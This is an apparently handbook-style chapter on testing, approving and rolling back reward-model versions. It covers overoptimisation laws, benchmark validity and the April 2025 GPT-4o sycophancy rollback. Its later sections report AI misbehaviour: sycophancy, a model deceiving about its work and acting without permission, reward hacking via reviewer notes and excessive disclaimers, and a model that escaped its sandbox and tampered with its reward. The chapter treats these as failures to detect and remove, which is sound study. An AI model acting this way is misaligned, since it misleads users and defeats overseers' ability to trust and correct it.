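After an audit finds a bias in a reward model, a team may train a new version to remove the bias and then has to decide whether that version can replace the old one. The team faces a similar decision when it wants to reuse an existing reward model, perhaps a public one, with a different policy or for a different task.

### Why the policy belongs in the test

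During reinforcement learning, a reward model scores only the answers that the current policy generates. Most test sets contain answers from other models, so they give indirect evidence of how the reward model will perform in training.

A reward model might give every correct solution to a mathematics problem a score of about 2 and every incorrect one about 0. If a policy solves half the problems it attempts, the scores clearly separate its good attempts from its bad ones. If a stronger policy solves 98% of them, nearly all its answers get the same score, so the scores provide almost no training signal even though the reward model is just as accurate.

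Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analysed this effect mathematically. They defined reward variance as the variance of the scores given to the answers a policy is likely to write to the same prompt. They proved a lower limit on the training time needed for a given improvement. This limit is proportional to 1 / variance^(1/3), so it is ten times higher when the variance is a thousand times smaller. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a policy far more slowly than an inaccurate one. Some of the proofs assume a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every possible answer, but experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory.

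Razin and colleagues also proved that the same reward model can produce high variance with one policy and low variance with another. A statement such as "version 3 passed its tests" is therefore incomplete unless it names the policy that wrote the answers.

### Six tests, from cheap to expensive

| Test | What it can rule out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Regression tests on fixed pairs | The return of known faults | Faults outside the stored pairs |
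| Ranking agreement on fresh answers | Large changes in which answers win | Mistakes that both versions share; changes in the size of score gaps |
| Comparison of score distributions | Shifts that would upset thresholds, weights or penalties | Whether the scores are right |
| Best-of-n selection | Faults that mild selection exposes | Faults that appear only after the policy has changed |
| Short training run | Fast failures, such as answers that keep getting longer | Slow failures |
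| Full training run | Most failures that the final evaluation measures | Rare behaviour; chance differences between runs |

In a regression test, the total score can hide changes. Suppose both versions rank 430 of 500 stored pairs correctly. The new version may have fixed 30 pairs and broken 30 others, so somebody should read the 30 broken ones. Some pairs, such as those from earlier bias audits, can go on a list that every version must rank correctly.

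A version that passes all of n independent tests may still fail on others, and the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Rewordings of one question aren't independent, so ten of them shouldn't count as ten tests. In *HERALD*, the audit of citation rewards, Liu and colleagues had 800 saved episodes, but these covered only 600 different questions, of which 593 suited all the main attacks. They therefore used n = 593, which gives an upper limit of 0.5%.

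To measure ranking agreement, the team takes new answers from the current policy and checks how often both versions order a pair the same way. Two versions that are each 85% accurate can disagree on as many as 30% of pairs. To find out which version is more accurate, people need to judge only the pairs on which the versions disagree, because on the rest both are right or both are wrong. If the versions disagree on 120 of 1,000 pairs, and people side with the new version on 80 and the old one on 40, the new version is 4 percentage points more accurate on this policy's answers.

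Best-of-n selection means sampling n answers to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. With 500 prompts and n = 16, the policy generates 8,000 answers, and both versions of the reward model score the same set. People then compare the two selected answers for each prompt without knowing which version selected which. An independent grader can also make this comparison, but neither version can, because each has already given its own selection the highest score.

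Liu and colleagues' comparison of the old and the repaired reward is a good example of how to set up a short training run. Both runs used the same starting checkpoint, seed and question order, and each stopped after about 5 million generated tokens. The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin in advance, which required the entire confidence interval for the change in exactly correct answers to lie above −2 points. With 256 questions per benchmark, the repaired reward passed on two benchmarks and failed on the third.

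A new policy can fail such a test without being worse, because the interval may be too wide. Suppose two policies are equally good, but on 10% of questions one is right and the other wrong. With 256 questions, the 95% interval is about ±3.9 points, so the new policy would fail a limit of −2 even if both policies got the same number right. Narrowing the interval to ±2 points would take about 960 questions.

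A full run comes closest to real use, but it is too expensive for every candidate. The cheaper tests reduce the number of candidates that need a full run.

### Equal rankings can train different policies

Two versions can rank every pair of answers identically and still train different policies, because reinforcement learning also responds to the size of the score gaps. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so training maximises

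average reward − b × KL divergence.

Here b is the strength of the penalty. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average of log(P / P0) over the policy's answers, where P is an answer's current probability and P0 is its starting probability.

At the optimum, r − b × log(P / P0) must be the same for every answer. If it were higher for one answer, moving a little probability to that answer would increase the total. Solving for P gives

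P is proportional to P0 × exp(r / b).

Suppose two answers are equally likely at the start, their scores differ by 1, and b = 0.5. After training, the better answer is exp(1 / 0.5) = 7.4 times as likely as the other, which gives it 88% of the probability. If a new version of the reward model doubles every score gap, the ratio becomes exp(4) = 54.6 and the better answer gets 98%. The two versions have the same accuracy on any test set, but the policy trained with the new one gives the other answer about 2% of the time instead of 12%.

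The version record therefore has to include both the penalty strength and the convention for writing it. *RewardBench 2* uses β for the penalty itself, which is b here. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) writes the optimum with exp(β × r), so its β is 1 / b. An entry that gives only "β = 0.05" could mean a penalty of 0.05 or of 20.

### Rescaling the new version

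If the new version only shifts or stretches the scores, the team can undo the change by scoring a fixed set of the current policy's answers with both versions and matching the means and standard deviations. Suppose the old scores have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8, and the new ones have a mean of 3.1 and a standard deviation of 1.6. A new score of 4.7 then becomes (4.7 − 3.1) × 0.8 / 1.6 + 0.4 = 1.2. Doubling b would have the same effect on the optimal policy, but it wouldn't fix a rule that discards answers below a fixed score.

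Rescaling can't correct a change in the relative sizes of the gaps. In this example, both versions rank three equally likely answers in the same order, and b is 0.5:

| Answer | Old score | Share under old version | New score | Share under new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 86.7% | 2.0 | 95.6% |
| B | 1.0 | 11.7% | 0.2 | 2.6% |
| C | 0.0 | 1.6% | 0.0 | 1.8% |

No single factor can rescale the new scores to restore both original gaps of 1.0. Multiplying them by 0.56, for example, would restore the gap between A and B but leave a gap of only 0.11 between B and C.

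A new version of a reward model can also change the gaps between scores by different amounts in different subjects. If it doubles the gaps on programming questions and halves them on casual conversation, the overall spread may look unchanged. The team should therefore compare spreads separately for each subject, using score differences between answers to the same prompt.

Some training algorithms standardise the scores for each prompt by subtracting the mean of a group of answers and dividing by their standard deviation. This makes multiplying all the scores by the same positive number harmless, but it also magnifies trivial differences. In a group of two answers, scores of 1.00 and 1.01 become −1 and +1, as do scores of 0 and 3.

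### How far a policy can follow a reward model

Even a well-scaled reward model only approximates what people want. As the policy is optimised for higher scores, its answers improve at first, but may later get worse while the scores keep rising. This is called overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect and became the field's standard account of reward models as useful only within a limited range.

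Human judgements at every stage of training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers set aside 10% for testing and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and measured the result with the gold model. Because the gold model produced all the labels, its score was the true reward by definition.

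One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a small proxy chose the best of 10 answers, it picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. From 100 answers, it picked one about a tornado. The proxy's score for the chosen answer rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for a single question are noisy, though, and when the proxy chose from 30,000 answers, it picked a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55.

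Averaged over many questions, the results followed simple curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R the gain in true reward. Then

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d).

Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model (this β is unrelated to the penalty). A higher α means a faster initial gain, and a higher β means that overoptimisation sets in sooner. The gain peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, this is at d = α / (2β), where the gain is α² / (4β). For reinforcement learning, it is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is β × d.

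For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 16 answers gives 1.84 and choosing from 1,000 gives 5.9. Gao and colleagues chose their formula for best-of-n using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000 and found that it fitted well. They add that their formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting policy.

These curves show why a small best-of-n test can recommend the wrong version. Suppose the old version has α = 1.0 and β = 0.20, and the new one has α = 1.2 and β = 0.30:

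| Number of answers to choose from | Distance d | True gain, old version | True gain, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 | 1.08 |
| about 150 | 2.0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| about 22,000 | 3.0 | 1.20 | 0.90 |

The new version does better on the best-of-16 test, but its true reward peaks earlier, at d = 2.0 instead of 2.5, and declines faster. If training goes well past that point, the old version is the better choice.

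### What changes the limit

Larger reward models had lower values of β in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, so they withstood more optimisation. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. Repeating the same data four times made no difference.

The true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, although the larger policy gained less because it was better at the start. This is mild evidence, from only two policy sizes, that a limit measured with one policy can apply to a larger one from the same family.

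A limit measured with best-of-n doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning, which needed far more KL divergence to reach the same reward. A stronger KL penalty didn't improve the true reward at a given KL divergence. Its effect was much like ending the run earlier, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Training a new reward model on fresh comparisons as the policy changes should extend the range. If a team divides a run into k equal parts and retrains the reward model for each, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of β × d × log k. This prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every part and that the distances add up. The researchers did not test the prediction.

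The experiments also leave out the mistakes people make when comparing answers, because the gold model was correct by definition. A real reward model may therefore reach its limit earlier.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preference pairs, when quality is measured by win rates judged by GPT-4. Leaving out the reward model therefore doesn't remove the limit on how far a model can be optimized before quality falls. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the relationship is uncertain.

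Aouad and colleagues studied the effect of the amount of preference data, for which the 2022 paper had found no clean law. They derived that the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either log M or K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, compared with 99.0% for a curve based on log M without the square root and 57.1% for a straight line in M.

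The returns from more data are therefore small. Doubling a dataset from 30,000 to 60,000 comparisons raises the square root of log M by about 3% and justifies only about 0.7 more KL divergence, so a reward model version trained on twice the data may not allow a much longer run. The trend held when noise changed a third of the labels, but the experiments involved selecting or reweighting stored answers, without training a policy or using human judgements.

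A team can measure the limit for its own reward model by saving the policy at intervals during a training run and having people judge each saved version's answers. The version record should include the KL divergence at which quality stops improving, along with the algorithm and policy used.

### How well benchmark scores predict trained policies

Teams often choose reward models by their benchmark accuracy, which is a good predictor of performance in best-of-n selection. *RewardBench 2* tested 113 reward models by having each one pick the best of 16 answers on seven tasks. The correlation between benchmark score and task performance was 0.87.

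For reinforcement learning, by contrast, the benchmark could identify poor reward models but couldn't separate decent ones from very good ones. *RewardBench 2* trained the same starting policy, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, separately with each of 17 reward models. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies with similar averages, close to the 60.3 that direct preference optimisation reached with the same data. These results use the best checkpoint of each run, so they can hide a decline later in training.

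Other experiments found weak or negative relationships between benchmark scores and policy quality. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), among top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to train worse policies. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a higher RewardBench score didn't necessarily lead to a better policy on the chat benchmark ArenaHard. In its experiments, a reward model with 7 billion parameters led to longer and longer answers, while one with 72 billion kept lengths much more stable. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which covers preferences that differ between users, the best of three benchmarks had a rank correlation of only 0.37 with the results of reinforcement learning.

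In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two graders that write out their reasons, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, and found almost equal accuracy on three benchmarks (74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, for instance). They then used each grader to train the same policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

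The researchers suspected that RRM-32B often reached the right verdict for a bad reason, such as preferring a comforting answer because it used bullet points. They had Gemini 3 Pro compare each grader's reasons with reference reasons. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts, and Qwen3-14B did so for 40% of its own. The researchers also trained their own graders, rewarding some only for correct verdicts and others for correct verdicts with sound reasons. The policy's average score before training was 53.9.

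| Grader | Correct verdicts (%) | Correct verdicts with sound reasons (%) | Trained policy's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9 | 39.5 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts | 72.9 | 40.4 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 73.1 | 47.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3 | 54.0 | 61.7 |

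Across the graders tested, including RRM-32B, the correlation between a grader's accuracy and the policy's average score was 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. The correlation was 0.92 to 0.96 when graders were measured by their share of correct verdicts with sound reasons. These high figures come from few graders, so a single collapsed policy could account for much of the correlation. Small differences in this share also predicted little. Training the 14B grader on verdicts lowered the share by 4.4 points, but the resulting policy was slightly better. Checking a grader's reasons is still a useful additional test, although it doesn't work for reward models that return only a number.

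### Using a reward model with a different policy or task

*RewardBench 2* found that results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy had different starting points. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct often failed to improve the policy, Tulu 3 8B, even with high benchmark scores. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct descend from the same pre-trained Llama model, so a difference in later training was enough to cause the drop. Performance also fell when the reward model and the policy were trained on different prompts. *RewardBench 2* therefore advises teams to train their own reward model using a successful model's recipe, starting from a model in the policy's lineage.

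This advice is based on one policy and one training algorithm. The difference in starting points may not be the whole explanation, because the reward models could also have had different score scales. The two penalty strengths tested, 0.05 and 0.0325, would not have compensated for a large difference in scale.

Results from *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) suggest that a shared base model isn't always necessary. In one set of runs, the policy was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The table compares a reward model from another family, InternLM2, with a Skywork reward model that is itself built on Llama 3.1 8B:

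| Benchmark | Policy before training | Trained with InternLM2 7B | Trained with Skywork 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 23.7 | 48.6 | 50.0 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 42.3 | 45.3 | 39.8 |
| FoFo (following instructions) | 37.0 | 30.6 | 32.4 |

The shared base model gave no consistent advantage. Both reward models doubled the policy's score on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval but made it worse at the instructions tested by FoFo, so a team that looked only at AlpacaEval would have approved either one. Since the two papers disagree, the safest course when the base models differ is to do a short training run rather than reject the reward model immediately.

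If the policy and the reward model use different tokenizers, the training program has to convert every answer back into text and then apply the reward model's own tokenizer and chat template. *RewardBench 2* avoided this complication by using only reward models that shared the policy's tokenizer.

Reusing a reward model on a new task is often riskier than reusing it with a new policy. In their survey, Liu and colleagues conclude that many reward models generalise poorly to new subjects, difficulty levels and answer formats. An average score can hide this. On *RewardBench 2*, QRM-Gemma-2-27B scored 76.7% overall, but it chose the right answer for 95.8% of the safety items and only 37.2% of the items on following precise instructions, where guessing would give 25%. Before reusing a reward model, a team should collect a few hundred pairs from the new task and have experts judge them.

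### Chance differences and ensembles

Training with several seeds shows how far a team can trust a small difference in accuracy. Suppose five seeds of the old recipe have accuracies of 70.9%, 71.4%, 71.8%, 72.3% and 72.6%. Their standard deviation is about 0.7 points. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.0 (0.7 × √2), so two runs of the same recipe would differ by one point or more about 30% of the time. If the team trained five seeds of each recipe and compared the averages, a one-point gap would be fairly convincing.

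Training the old recipe with different seeds also gives a baseline for ranking agreement. If two models trained this way agree on 88% of fresh pairs, 87% agreement between the old and new versions is normal, but 75% means the standard has changed.

Accuracy on ordinary test data can understate the differences between seeds. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that reward models with similar accuracy could give very different rewards once a policy had been optimised against one of them, because the policy had learned to exploit mistakes specific to that model.

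An ensemble combines several reward models to make such exploitation harder. Suppose three models score an ordinary answer at 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9, and score an answer that exploits a weakness in two of them at 2.1, 2.0 and −0.5. The exploiting answer has the higher average, 1.2 compared with 1.0. If the team uses the lowest score instead, the ordinary answer ranks higher, with 0.9 compared with −0.5. But one overly strict model can then give a good answer a low final score.

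In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, ensembles of reward models reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate reward hacking. They worked better when each member was pre-trained separately than when members differed only in the seed used for the last stage of training. Some exploits still succeeded because every member made the same mistake. An ensemble of three takes about three times as much computing to run as a single model, and few teams can afford separate pre-training runs.

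For versioning, an ensemble counts as one reward. Replacing a single member can change which score is lowest, so the team has to repeat the tests on the whole ensemble.

### Deciding what to do with a version

The team should set its limits before it sees the results, using the variation between seeds as a guide. The table applies to a reward model that the team has tested on answers from the policy it intends to train.

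| Test results | Decision | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| All required pairs pass, rankings agree about as well as two seeds of the old recipe, score gaps match, and a short run stays within the limit | Replace | Use the new version up to the KL divergence at which the team has tested it |
| Rankings agree, but the scores have shifted or stretched by a constant factor | Recalibrate | Match the mean and spread, check each subject separately, then repeat the best-of-n test and the short run |
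| The recipe works elsewhere, but this reward model barely separates the policy's answers, or its accuracy on them is much lower than on its own test set | Retrain | Start from a model in the policy's lineage and collect fresh comparisons of the policy's answers |
| A required pair fails, accuracy on the new task is close to chance, or people judge the policy's answers to be worse while the reward rises | Reject | Keep the old version within its tested range, and add the failure to the regression tests |

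## Approving, releasing and reversing a change

A new version of a reward can pass its tests and still do harm once a policy has trained on it. Change control is a set of rules for who may approve a new version, how to introduce it and how to withdraw it.

### What a change record contains

The customer-service company's rubric edit added four words, "in its first sentence", and took a few seconds to type. Under change control, the employee would first have completed a record like this invented one:

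| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Rubric b8f0 becomes 31ca, and the whole manifest c46b becomes 0d9e |
| Reason | Customers complain that they have to read two paragraphs to find the answer |
| Owner | A named person who answers for this reward |
| Reviewer | A named engineer who did not work on the edit |
| Release gates | All required pairs pass, and factual errors in the new policy's replies rise by no more than 1 point |
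| Staged release | 1% of conversations for a week, 10% for a week, then all |
| Reverse if | Complaints rise by a quarter, or the owner or the engineer on duty judges the replies harmful |
| Rollback | The previous policy with its own prompt; the last rehearsal took 35 minutes |

People can compare the result with the written reason for the change. If customers still complain about buried answers a month later, the change has failed, even if the reward went up. The reviewer needs the authority to reject the change and should be someone who didn't make it, because people want their own changes to succeed.

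The team should set the release gates before it sees any results. Suppose a new version is as good as the old one and has to pass ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of failing by chance alone. The probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A team that hasn't planned for this will get used to explaining failures away, and will probably explain away a real one too. To avoid this, the team could decide in advance to repeat any failed test once on new prompts and treat a second failure as final.

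An approval gate must also be able to stop a release. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits OpenAI to having safeguards in place before it deploys a system with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, and extends that commitment to development for systems with "Critical" capability. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and management decides, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI published the framework on April 15, 2025, and ten days later completed a release that went wrong in a way none of those categories covered.

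### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a failed release in unusual detail. Since launching GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024, the company had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. For such updates, staff often tested many small training changes separately, combined them into one model and evaluated that model for launch.

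The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains from earlier conversations) and fresher data, among other things. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

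The combined model then went through review. Its scores on stored test sets generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives two versions to different groups of users, the small group with the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but nobody had listed it as something to look for in the hands-on testing, and no launch evaluation measured it. OpenAI weighed the good results against the testers' concerns and launched the model.

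| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | Began the release |
| Friday, April 25 | Completed it |
| Saturday and Sunday | Monitored usage and feedback, and concluded by Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable |
| Late Sunday night | Changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation, to reduce the harm |
| Monday, April 28 | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |

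The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed this to too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It also said that 500 million people used ChatGPT every week. Releasing an update to 1% of them would expose 5 million people, so even the first stage of a release needs careful preparation for a product of this size.

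The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also part of the new reward. A policy trained to get thumbs-up ratings will tend to get more of them whether or not its answers are better. A larger test would have measured the ratings more precisely but would not have fixed this problem.

The software developer Simon Willison compared OpenAI's account with a good report on a service outage. In a post also called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) argues that OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers. This is persuasive in hindsight, but OpenAI's account omits how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. Blocking a release whenever a tester is uneasy might stop many good ones. A better rule might be to delay the release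 until somebody has turned the tester's doubt into a test. For this update, that could have meant collecting 200 conversations in which the user was wrong and counting how often each version of the model agreed with them.

### How separate changes dilute a signal

An invented example shows how a combination can fail when its parts do not. Suppose the reward combines a primary signal, with weight w, and a user feedback signal, with weight 1 − w. An honest answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 on user feedback. A flattering answer scores 0.4 and 1.0. Their rewards are

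honest: 1.0 × w + 0.2 × (1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.8w

flattering: 0.4 × w + 1.0 × (1 − w) = 1.0 − 0.6w.

The two are equal when 1.4w = 0.8, so w = 4/7, or about 0.57. Below that weight, the flattering answer gets the higher reward. The last column below gives the share of flattering answers after training if both answers start out equally likely and the KL penalty strength is 0.1.

| Primary weight w | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Flattering share after training |
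|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.2% |
| 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 21% |
| 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 50% |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 73% |

Now suppose one team adds the user feedback signal at half the weight of the primary signal. After the weights are scaled to sum to 1, the primary signal's weight is 1 / 1.5 = 0.67. Another team adds a signal for using details from earlier conversations, also at half weight, and it too scores these two answers 0.2 and 1.0. Each team tests only its own change and correctly reports that the honest answer still scores higher. With both changes, the primary signal's weight falls to 1 / 2 = 0.50, and the flattering answer scores higher.

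The separate tests could have given a warning if they had recorded the gap between the answers as well as the winner. Each change alone reduced the gap from 0.60 to 0.13, which raised the share of flattering answers from 0.2% to 21%.

A signal's influence also depends on the spread of its scores, so a new version of one signal can change which answer gets the higher total reward even if w stays the same. With w = 0.6, the honest answer scores 0.68 and the flattering answer 0.64, but if the feedback scores double, the honest answer scores 0.76 and the flattering answer 1.04. A reviewer should therefore check how much each signal contributes to the differences in total reward between answers to the same prompt.

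Five changes can form 26 combinations of two or more, and few teams have the compute to train a policy on each. It is more practical to test the full combination and then five versions that each leave out one change. In the example, leaving out either new signal makes the honest answer score higher again, so this test would show that both contributed. OpenAI hasn't published the weights of its signals, so outsiders can't tell how close the earlier GPT-4o models were to such a tipping point.

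### What OpenAI promised and what it did

After the rollback, OpenAI announced that it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It also promised to

- treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is indirect or qualitative and the A/B tests look good
- add a trial phase before some launches, called "alpha", for users who volunteer to give feedback
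- give more weight to hands-on testing
- improve its stored test sets and A/B tests
- evaluate more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The best evidence that a model's behaviour can now block its launch is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. These problems showed up in alignment tests, however, so the decision doesn't show what OpenAI would do today in a situation like that of April 2025, when the tests looked good and only people had doubts.

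In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also describes an earlier check, an alignment evaluation that the model had to pass before internal use. In a policy statement from the same month, OpenAI says the evaluation comes before "broader" internal deployment, so some employees may have used the model before it passed.

There is also some evidence that OpenAI has acted on its promise to improve tests. The Model Spec evaluations that Guo and Wolfe described appeared in 2026. In June of that year, OpenAI published Deployment Simulation, which replays earlier conversations using a candidate model to estimate how it would behave after release. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026), a short summary, reports OpenAI's claim that this improved its risk estimates for GPT-5-series models. Real conversations include the personal questions on which sycophancy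 does the most harm, so these replays are probably a better test than a fixed benchmark, provided somebody scores the answers for sycophancy.

Trial use also catches faults that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that the company first gave to a limited group of employees. The model behaved in unwanted ways that existing evaluations had not captured, so OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations and monitoring from the failures, and then restored limited access. Because this trial was internal, it is not evidence that the alpha phase for volunteers became routine. The promised changes also did not stop the goblin habit from reaching GPT-5.1 users that November, which is consistent with OpenAI's warning that its evaluations won't catch everything.

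### What a rollback can and cannot undo

When a company serves a model over the internet, it can replace a faulty version with the previous one for every user. This works quickly only if the company still has the old weights, prompt and safety filters in a form that runs on its current machines, which it can check by rehearsing a rollback. OpenAI says its rollback took about a day because it had to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. The company should also withdraw any emergency prompt along with the faulty model, since instructions written to reduce flattery could make the older model needlessly blunt.

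Replacing a faulty model does not undo all of its effects. Some users will already have acted on its bad advice. Users' ratings of its answers may also be in a feedback dataset, and training on them could lead a later reward model to score flattery highly, so the company needs to label the ratings from when it was in use.

Replacing a faulty reward does even less by itself, because the trained policy keeps what it learned and can pass the habit on to later models, as probably happened with the goblins. In its September 2026 training guidelines, OpenAI recommends that developers make it easy to identify every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading, so that they can remove the effects. This recommendation amounts to a lineage graph for models, and IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, highlights it.

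### Removing what the policy has learned

The most thorough remedy is to return to a checkpoint (a saved state of the policy) from before the fault and retrain with a corrected reward. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case from February of that year. During reinforcement learning, Claude Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also exploited a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from a checkpoint from before these habits appeared.

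This required a suitable checkpoint and a way to find it. If a run has 16 saved checkpoints and the habit persists once it appears, a team can find the first affected one with about four tests by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range. A habit that grows slowly has no clear starting point, so the team has to decide how much of it to accept. The team also has to correct the reward before resuming training, or the policy will probably learn the habit again.

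OpenAI plans to go back further with GPT-6.1 Astra. It hopes to start new reinforcement learning runs from the same base model, according to the Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. This would discard far more work than three days of training, but OpenAI would not need to find out when in the run the deception began.

| Remedy | What it can fix | Main weakness | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
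| Retraining from an earlier checkpoint | Everything the policy learned after that checkpoint | Loses useful training too, and needs a checkpoint from before the fault | Days to months |
| Filtering data | Future models that would have trained on the affected examples | Doesn't change the current model, and misses examples that the filter can't recognise | Days, plus the next training run |
| Corrective training | The habit in the current model | May overcorrect, or remove the habit only in situations like the training examples | Days to weeks |
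| Temporary prompt instruction | Behaviour wherever the company controls the prompt | Leaves the weights unchanged | Minutes to hours |

The speeds are rough estimates. The remedies work at different points, so a team may need several. After a serious fault, it could add a prompt instruction on the first evening, swap the served model the next day, filter the data over the following week and then retrain from an earlier checkpoint. The prompt instruction needs an end date, because the team will have little pressure to finish the slower work once complaints stop.

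Corrective training is attractive because it keeps everything else the policy has learned. Anthropic found evidence that training environments designed to teach aligned behaviour can substantially reduce reward hacking. But when Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to train biases out of reward models, they may have overcorrected for lists and flattery, and a policy could be overcorrected in the same way. The retrained policy is a new version, so the team should repeat its full set of tests.

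### Stopping part of a training run

A training environment supplies both the tasks and the reward for them, so removing one is another way to roll back part of a reward. Anthropic did this on a large scale in 2026.

By spring, Anthropic's staff were producing environments faster than its review system could check them, and some runs had accidentally given graders access to the chain of thought. In April, the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the underlying software, wrote a specification that every reward and environment has to meet, and required each repaired environment to pass a new certification before it could be used in another run. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks.

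The new process still let some faults through. In some cases, human reviewers dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, and the faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. One simple rule would be to treat each dismissal as a change that needs a written reason and a second reviewer.

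To find out what such faults can do, Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 of its own environments that models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox (the isolated system it was supposed to work in), attacked simulated infrastructure and tampered with its own reward function. The same model before this training and several public Claude models misbehaved less. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding exploits can produce much wider misbehaviour. It doesn't show how much harm a smaller share of faulty environments does in a normal training mix, because Anthropic chose all 80 for their faults.

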